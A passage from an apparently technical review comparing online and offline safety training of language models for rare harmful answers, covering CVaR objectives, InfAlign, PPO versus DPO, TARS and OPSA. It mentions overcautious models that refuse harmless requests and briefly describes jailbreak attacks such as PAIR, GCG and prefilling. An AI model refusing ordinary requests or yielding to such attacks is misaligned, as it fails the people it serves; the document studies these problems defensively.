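Here $G$ is an answer's reward minus its KL penalty. The best $\eta$ is the value of $G$ below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers fall, and a small second network learns to predict it for each prompt and risk level. Only answers with $G$ below $\eta$ add to the objective's penalty term, each with a weight of $1/\alpha$.

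The main experiments trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One task was to reduce harmful answers to prompts from Safe-RLHF. The scores below are for risk levels that the model had not trained on, and higher scores mean less harm. The two fixed-risk models were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Model | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
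|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed-risk training, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed-risk training, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned training | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The worst fifth of the answers were much worse after training at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is close to ordinary RLHF, than after training at $\alpha = 0.1$. The model trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ also did slightly better over the worst 80 percent, so the more cautious training had no visible drawback on this task. On film reviews, the model trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 0.79 over the worst 80 percent and the model trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ scored 0.89, but both scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25.

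With perfect optimisation, however, the choice of $\alpha$ would make no difference. Putting the formula for the ordinary RLHF optimum into $G$ gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x)$$

for every answer. The worst tenth of the answers then has the same $G$ as the rest. The average of a worst fraction can never exceed the overall average, and the ordinary optimum already has the highest possible overall average. It therefore also has the highest possible CVaR at every $\alpha$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, this objective would still leave 67 harmful answers per million.

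The improvements that Liu and colleagues measured must therefore come from training that falls short of this optimum, as expected with a small network and a limited number of steps. Such improvements can still be useful, since no real model reaches the optimum. But because they depend on falling short of it, lowering $\alpha$ in this objective does not guarantee a smaller tail, whereas widening the reward gap does.

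The smallest risk level in these experiments, 0.1, is a thousand times a tail probability of one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose $\alpha$, but note that energy-sector studies often use values from 0.01 to 0.1.

### Training for the worst of N answers

A user who keeps asking until the model complies effectively chooses the worst of $N$ answers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to account for this selection. The paper measures success by the worst-of-$N$ win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the worst of $N$ answers from the trained model is better than the worst of $N$ from the reference policy.

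Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best policy for this goal is also the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. Finding the exact transformation for a real model is impractical, so they use an approximation with three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward. For each prompt, the reference policy writes 100 answers. The calibrated reward $u$ of any new answer is the share of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting as half.
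2. Transform the calibrated reward with an exponential function. For worst-of-$N$ training, this is $\Phi(u) = -e^{tu}$ with a negative $t$, such as −10.
3. Train the model with PPO on the transformed reward.

Calibration puts the rewards for every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the transformation then gives the most weight to differences near the bottom of that scale. With $t = -10$, an answer that outscores none of the reference answers gets −1, one that outscores a tenth of them gets about −0.37, and one that outscores half gets about −0.007. Improving an answer from the bottom to the tenth percentile raises the reward about 90 times as much as improving it from the middle to the top.

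They tested the method on Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, with a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the model and a larger version as the judge. The method's worst-of-$N$ win rate was up to 5 percent higher than the best competing method's. This result is apparently for $N = 4$, the value for which their simulations had favoured $t = -10$. They also report an improvement for $N = 32$. The judge agreed with human preferences on 77 percent of harmlessness pairs, so the measured gain depends partly on the judge's errors.

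Four samples provide little information about a very rare answer. Selecting the worst of $N$ makes any answer at most $N$ times as common. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the worst of four is harmful in only 0.04 percent of cases, and the worst of 32 in 0.32 percent. Almost all the comparisons would be between two refusals, so a model could raise its win rate by improving its clumsiest refusals without changing its tail probability.

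Calibration has a similar weakness because it keeps the ranking of the answers but discards the differences between their scores. Suppose the 100 reference answers to a prompt are all refusals. A harmful answer that scores below all of them gets −1 after the transformation, and a refusal that outscores just one of them gets about −0.90. The original reward model might have scored these two answers many points apart. Training on the transformed reward would push down the poorest refusals almost as strongly as the harmful answer, even though they are safe.

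### What reweighting can do for rare answers

If each of the 512 answers in a batch has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, only about 5 percent of batches contain a harmful answer. In the other batches, the worst answers are the worst refusals, so giving them more weight does little to make harmful answers rarer and can cause displacement.

When a harmful answer does appear, reweighting gives it more influence. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the algorithm keeps about 103 of the 512 answers, including the harmful one, whose influence is then about five times as large. In the two-answer toy model, each hundredfold reduction in $p$ then takes a fifth as much training as without reweighting, but still takes 100 times as long as the previous reduction.

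Chaudhary and colleagues' film-review runs used 194 batches of 128 continuations, or about 25,000 in total. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would have turned up two or three times in the whole run. By contrast, if a model fails once in 100 times, more than 99 percent of batches of 512 contain a failure, so an objective that stresses the worst answers has a failure to train on in nearly every update. These objectives should therefore help most with failures that are uncommon but still appear regularly in the samples. To reduce rarer failures, a trainer would have to combine these objectives with a method that makes such failures more frequent, such as an adversarial prompter.

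### Which methods need fresh samples

All the training runs described here drew answers from the current model, but the objectives differ in how much they depend on that.

| Objective | Why it uses the current model | Offline version |
|---|---|---|
| Average-cost constraint | To estimate the average cost | Peng and colleagues cite two that use losses similar to DPO's |
| Rectified constraint | To find unsafe answers and set $\lambda$ | Possible with a fixed $\lambda$, using the combined score to rank fixed answers |
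| CVaR | To find the worst fraction of the model's own answers | Needs fixed data that represent the model's tail |
| InfAlign | For the PPO step only | IPO, if the calibrated reward is left untransformed |

InfAlign would be fairly easy to move offline. The algorithm collects its 100 calibration answers per prompt from the reference policy before PPO begins. Without the exponential transformation, InfAlign has the same objective as IPO, an offline method that trains on fixed preference pairs. A trainer could still use the transformed scores to rank or weight fixed pairs, although Balashankar and colleagues tested the transformation only with PPO.

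CVaR is harder to optimize offline because the worst tenth of a model's answers changes as the model improves. A fixed dataset can represent those answers only if it contains them and the trainer reweights each one by how likely the current model is to give it. Reweighting can't supply answers that are missing from the data, so this approach has the same coverage problem as DPO.

However, offline training can emphasise known harmful answers far more strongly than these objectives do. If every preference pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer, half of the responses in the dataset are harmful. When the model gives that type of harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the dataset contains it at 5,000 times its natural frequency, whereas CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ multiplies its weight by five.

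## What safety experiments show when online and offline training are compared

In most direct comparisons of safety training methods, the online model was safer, even though offline pairs can emphasise known harmful answers. But the tests use only one or a few answers per prompt, so they measure average failure rates, not the risk of rare harmful answers. Most of the comparisons also change more than how fresh the samples are. The online run may use a different loss, replace human labels with a reward model, or train the model to reason before it answers, and any of these could explain the result.

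### PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran an early comparison of DPO and PPO, using Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of responses with separate expert labels for helpfulness and safety. If both responses in a pair were safe, the researchers preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. The model had first learned to follow instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset, after which 41.6 percent of its answers were safe. Both methods used $\beta = 0.1$, and PPO sampled its training responses at temperature 1 from the 200 most probable tokens. For the test, the researchers scored answers with two models released by SafeRLHF's creators, one for helpfulness and one for harm, neither of which was used in training.

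| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
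| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

From the same starting model and dataset, PPO gave safe answers 99.5 percent of the time and DPO 55.4 percent, a gap of 44.1 points. Three changes to DPO's training, none of which used fresh samples, closed 40.4 of those points. Supervised training on safe answers before DPO added 16.4 points, dropping pairs of two unsafe answers added 9.0, and dropping pairs of two safe answers added 15.0. The supervised training raised PPO's share of safe answers by only 0.1 points.

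Iterative DPO closed the rest of the gap. It started from the model with the extra supervised training. The first round, on its own, was offline training on pairs that the model had generated and a reward model had labelled. It cut the share of unsafe answers from 28.2 to 13.3 percent. The second round used responses from a model that DPO had already changed, and the share fell to 0.3 percent.

This drop is the paper's best evidence that fresh samples help, because the loss and the source of the labels stayed the same. But the second round also added more training, and Xu and colleagues do not report a run that simply kept training on the first round's pairs. Each round also made the latest model the new reference policy. If the reward model stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the ideal policy after $k$ rounds is

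$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Four rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same ideal policy as one round with $\beta = 0.025$, and a smaller $\beta$ gives a smaller tail. Part of the improvement may come from this weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. PPO may have had a similar advantage, since Xu and colleagues recommend slowly updating its reference model towards the policy.

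The same DPO loss produced safety rates of both 55.4 and 99.9 percent, so the loss alone did not keep DPO's safety low. This may hold only for fairly simple behaviour such as refusing. On introductory programming problems, where test cases provided nearly perfect labels, iterative DPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6 to 34.2 percent, while PPO raised it to 44.4 percent. Even in the safety experiment, iterative DPO's answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

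PPO also depends on its preference data. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, PPO's share of safe answers fell from 99.5 to 92.6 percent. When they also removed the pairs in which both answers were safe, the share was 94.9 percent, slightly below DPO's 95.8 percent on the same filtered data. This comparison is not quite even, because DPO started from the model with extra supervised training and PPO apparently did not. The PPO model trained without either kind of pair often declined to answer, and its helpfulness score fell to −8.04. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer rewards only safety, so refusing always scores well.

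The test could favour PPO and iterative DPO because both train against a reward model that probably learned from much the same kind of labels as the test's scoring models. If the reward and scoring models miss the same kinds of harmful answers, training could make those answers more common without lowering the measured safety rate.

Xu and colleagues give one safety rate per model and do not state the number of test prompts or how they decoded the answers. The 0.4-point difference between PPO and iterative DPO therefore does not show which method leaves fewer rare harmful answers. With the older Llama-1-7B, iterative DPO also had a slightly higher safety rate, at 100.0 percent, compared with 98.6 for PPO and 93.1 for ordinary DPO.

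### Who writes the answers in DPO pairs

The first round of iterative DPO changed both who wrote the responses and where the labels came from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, looked more closely at the effect of who wrote the responses. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned them on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, changing only how they made the pairs. All the runs used $\beta = 0.1$ and fixed pairs, so the experiment compares offline datasets and includes no online training.

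For the test, each model answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Source of the pairs | Harmful answers, average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22.2% | 4–39% |
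| Original SafeRLHF pairs with human labels | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Answers from six similar models, ranked by a reward model | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's answer preferred to the model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer preferred to the model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate of harmful answers for all six models. Wang and colleagues emphasise DPO's poor results when it learned to prefer a stronger model's answers. But DPO did just as badly with SafeRLHF's preferred answers, which came from fairly weak Alpaca models. The pool of 11 models included GPT-4o and four larger models, yet training on that pool gave less than half as many harmful answers. The strength of the outside model is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

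The three worst datasets also always took the preferred answer from another source and the rejected answer from the model being trained, regardless of which was safer. DPO could therefore rank every pair correctly from writing style alone. It could even lower the probability of a good refusal because the model being trained had written it. When a reward model picked both answers from one pool, answers from the same source could be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

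The training curves fit this explanation. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, but it fell slowly with self-generated pairs. DPO trains less on a pair as the gap between its two answers grows, so a difference in style that opens the gap early leaves little training for safety.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Models were safest when the classifier did moderately well. If it separated the answers almost perfectly, style alone was probably enough to tell them apart, and if it did badly, the pairs probably contained little information about safety. The researchers could not identify which style features mattered. In one set of runs, the harmful rate was 51 percent originally, 49 percent after they matched the lengths of the answers, 60 percent after they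 cleaned up formatting, and 53 percent after they matched relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The ranking depends on how the tester counts failures. Wang and colleagues also counted answers that lacked a standard refusal phrase. On this measure, training on pairs from the pool of 11 models gave the lowest rate for five of the six models and tied with self-generated pairs for the sixth. After Llama-2-7B was trained on its own answers, 66 percent of its test answers lacked such a phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 10 percent harmful. Training on self-generated pairs evidently taught models to avoid harmful answers without always refusing in the usual words.

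The test measures an average and would miss nearly all rare failures. The best result, from one of the Mistral models, was one harmful answer in 100 requests, which is consistent with an average rate of up to about 5 percent. Broad ability tests would not have revealed the problem either, because scores on five general benchmarks were almost the same for every data source.

### Why self-generated pairs can help in one experiment and hurt in another

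In *Unintentional Unalignment*, DPO on self-generated pairs made Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose more than half of its refusals. Wang and colleagues, however, found that self-generated pairs produced the safest models of all the pairs they compared. The most likely explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers contrasted more in one study than in the other.

The Llama model already refused most of the requests and wrote only two responses to each, so most of its pairs consisted of two refusals. Wang and colleagues instead had each model write several responses and used a reward model to select the best and the worst. If a model gives a harmful answer a quarter of the time, eight responses have a 90 percent chance of including both a harmful and a harmless answer, compared with 37.5 percent for two. Choosing the best and worst responses matters more than the exact number of responses.

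Pairs made this way are useful because one answer is clearly safer but both are in the same model's style, so style can't be used to tell which is preferred. Pairs of two refusals lack this difference in safety. Pairs with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the model itself differ a lot, but much of the difference is in style.

Xu and colleagues' filtering results support this account, since removing pairs whose answers had the same safety label raised DPO's share of safe answers from 71.8 to 95.8 percent. The "gold" pairs in *Unintentional Unalignment* also support it, because they protected refusals even though other models had written the answers. People had labelled those answers, so the preference did not depend on which model wrote them. The experiments also differed in learning rate, starting models and number of prompts. No single run changed only the contrast between paired answers,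 so the explanation remains an inference.

If this is right, the advantage of self-generated pairs shrinks as a model becomes safer. When a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, a set of eight responses includes one only 0.8 percent of the time, and the best data source in Wang and colleagues' experiment becomes the one that damaged Llama. The trainer would then need harmful answers from elsewhere, preferably in a style close to the model's own.

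### Separating reinforcement learning from reasoning

Newer comparisons often use reasoning models, which can consider whether a request is harmful before answering it. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced TARS, a method for training such models. They also tested some of its components separately, which helps to show whether reinforcement learning improves safety without reasoning.

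TARS starts from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with no special training in reasoning, and has these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, for 1,000 harmful prompts.
2. Collect 2,000 new prompts, some harmful, some harmless and some that only sound harmful.
3. Have the current model write eight responses to each prompt.
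4. Score answers to harmful prompts with a moderation service, and answers to the other prompts with a general reward model.
5. Update the model with GRPO, and go through the prompts three times.

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute: GRPO without reasoning, supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers, and a form of DPO with reasoning. The DPO version used eight fixed responses per prompt and added a supervised term to the loss. They formed its preference pairs by ranking the responses with the same reward that TARS used. This avoids a complication in Xu and colleagues' comparison, where PPO learned from a reward model and ordinary DPO learned from the dataset's labels.

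The models were tested on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench under four types of attack, and a fine-tuned Llama model judged the responses. A separate test counted how often the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. TARS achieved the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, and GRPO without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning. Changing the share of harmful prompts in the training data made GRPO models more or less cautious, but had little effect on the safety of the supervised and DPO models. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to contribute something beyond reasoning.

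The result depended on the attack, however. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and GRPO without reasoning resisted it better than supervised training with reasoning did. Supervised training with reasoning did better against GCG, which adds a string of text found by searching with access to the model's weights. Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at the start of the response, where the reasoning should be. A model that reasons could write something harmful there and still give a safe final answer, an option that a model without reasoning lacked. The judge looked only at the text after the reasoning if the model had marked where the reasoning ended.

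The DPO result is weaker evidence against offline training than it appears. The experiment used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for DPO, 300 times the GRPO rate and 600 times the rate Wang and colleagues used for DPO. Learning rates are not directly comparable across methods, but a rate this high could damage a model. Kim and colleagues tried several other settings for supervised training without much improvement, but report no similar search for DPO.

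TARS gives the full score to any answer to a harmful prompt if the moderation service rates the answer's harm below 0.1. A group of eight ordinary refusals therefore produces no update, which avoids displacement, but the model learns nothing more about harmful answers. Half the prompts are harmful, so the whole run samples about 24,000 responses to harmful prompts. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear two or three times.

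The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful ones, the reward quickly stopped rising, the reasoning became short, and the model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Such a model might well give fewer rare harmful answers, because it refuses almost everything. A fair comparison therefore needs models that answer harmless requests about equally often.

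### How much the prompts and the reward matter

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on two main models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. Their online method, REINFORCE++, resembles PPO but has no value model. They ran it on prompts from STAR-1, a small safety dataset for reasoning models, and scored the responses with a general-purpose reward model. For supervised training, they used STAR-1's own answers to the same prompts. They also tested an offline preference method, contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), on a different dataset, R2D-R1.

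The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. A reward model scored the answers for AttaQ, and GPT-4o measured the refusal rate for AIR-Bench.

| Training | Distilled model, AttaQ | Distilled model, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
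| CPO, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning did best in every column, but on the distilled model the choice of data mattered more than the training method. Under supervised training, switching from R2D-R1 to STAR-1 added 0.20 on AttaQ and 0.18 on AIR-Bench. Replacing supervised training with reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts added only 0.02 and 0.07. The different datasets therefore probably explain most of the large gap between CPO and reinforcement learning on that model. On Qwen3-8B, CPO came within 0.03 of reinforcement learning on both benchmarks, even with the weaker data.

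The comparison on STAR-1 prompts does not isolate the effect of fresh samples either. Supervised training imitated one fixed answer to each prompt, while reinforcement learning used a reward model that could compare good and bad answers. To find out how much fresh samples add, a trainer could score a fixed set of the starting model's answers with the same reward model and train on those.

Jia and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty, as next-token entropy, at words such as "wait" and "but", where a reasoning model may change direction. Every model read the same reasoning, written by the original distilled model. On harmful requests, average entropy was 0.24 bits for the original model, 0.12 after supervised training and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration. Lower entropy may well mean fewer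 rare failures, but a one-in-10,000 alternative adds only about 0.0015 bits at a given point, so an average of 0.09 bits leaves room for many such alternatives.

### On-policy training without a reward

A model can train on fresh samples without a reward model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, a method in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, is given an added instruction to refuse harmful requests. The model being trained, called the student, is given only the request and writes a response. At every token of that response, the algorithm compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

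One experiment compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, an offline method. In both methods, the model teaches itself. In ThinkSafe, the model answers harmful requests with an instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier removes the unsafe answers. Supervised training then teaches the model to give the remaining answers without the instruction. Both methods used prompts from the same dataset, the same learning rate and three passes over the data. The models came from the Qwen3 family and DeepSeek's R1-Distill series.

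| Model | Harmful answers, ThinkSafe | Harmful answers, OPSA | Harmless requests refused, ThinkSafe | Harmless requests refused, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

OPSA led to fewer harmful answers in four of the five models, all except Qwen3-8B, which was already the safest. Qwen3-1.7B may have improved partly by becoming more cautious, since it also refused more harmless requests. The harm figures are averages over three benchmarks. The models answered using greedy decoding, and the classifier Llama-Guard judged the answers.

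Both methods train on the model's own writing and neither uses rewards, so this comparison tests the effect of fresh answers more closely than most. But the losses also differ. ThinkSafe raises the probability of each token in a fixed answer, while OPSA uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Applying OPSA's loss to ThinkSafe's fixed answers would separate the effect of freshness from the effect of the loss. Fu and colleagues also cite the ThinkSafe paper's finding that this kind of token-by-token teaching improved safety more than GRPO-style rewards did. If so, an offline method can beat an online one when its feedback is more detailed.

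Comparing whole vocabularies partly gets around the sampling problem. The student does not have to sample a compliant first token for the algorithm to see that its probability is too high. Take the toy model with two possible openings, and let $p$ be the student's probability of the compliant one and $q$ the teacher's. If training minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student, the student's logit for compliance relative to refusal changes at the rate

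$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(p - q)$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $q$ at one in a million, the push is about 0.0001. A reward that scores refusals 1 and harmful answers 0 gives the same average push, but it is concentrated in about one response in 10,000, while the divergence gives it with every response. A short run would therefore make steady progress where reward-based training might have nothing to learn from. Both pushes weaken as $p$ falls. OPSA mixes this divergence with the one in the opposite direction, whose push also shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$.

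The teacher also limits how safe the student can become. Once $p$ equals $q$, the push is zero, so the student ends up no safer than the original model with a safety instruction. Fu and colleagues chose that instruction from 30 candidates by counting how often each one turned a harmful greedy answer into a safe one. Instructions that did so more often led to safer students, but greedy answers reveal little about the teacher's rare harmful answers.

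OPSA's clearest advantage was against prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer. For R1-Distill-8B, the attack succeeded 8.2 percent of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.4 percent after OPSA. These models often complied with harmful requests at the start of training, so the student wrote many harmful openings and the teacher could train it to recover from them. On-policy training normally covers little of the text that follows a compliant opening, and a model that already refused nearly all harmful requests would give the teacher fewer chances to correct it.

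### Average rates and worst cases can disagree

Fu and colleagues came closest to measuring rare failures in their jailbreak tests. For 159 harmful requests, they reported both the average success rate over all attempts and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The attempts used different attack prompts or openings, so the results do not show how often a model would answer harmfully if given the same prompt repeatedly.

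Jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 1.4 percent of the time on average after ThinkSafe and 0.7 percent after OPSA. The share of requests with at least one success was 90.6 percent after ThinkSafe and 61.6 percent after OPSA. This second difference is close to what halving the average would produce, though it looks much larger than the first. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, halving that chance would raise the share of requests with no successes from 9.4 percent to its square root, about 31 percent, compared with the actual 38.4 percent after OPSA.

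The average and worst-case success rates can also rank the two training methods differently. Against R1-Distill-1.5B, these prompts succeeded on average 31.5 percent of the time after OPSA and 26.1 percent after ThinkSafe. Yet after ThinkSafe every request had at least one successful attempt, while after OPSA about five requests had none. Fu and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and attack, and in three of them the safer method by average rate was the less safe one in the worst case. Choosing the method with the lower average rate could therefore mean choosing the one that eventually gives harmful answers to more requests.

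None of these five studies trained a model both ways and then sampled a prompt thousands of times. If one model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 times on average, and another trained from the same checkpoint did so once in 20,000, a tester would need about 470,000 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is about 1,500 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, well below the 10,000 that Angell and colleagues collected.

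If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the tester would need about 1.1 million answers from each model instead of 470,000. But with 470,000 from each, the judge would flag only about 165 answers in total, few enough for people to read them all and discard the harmless ones.
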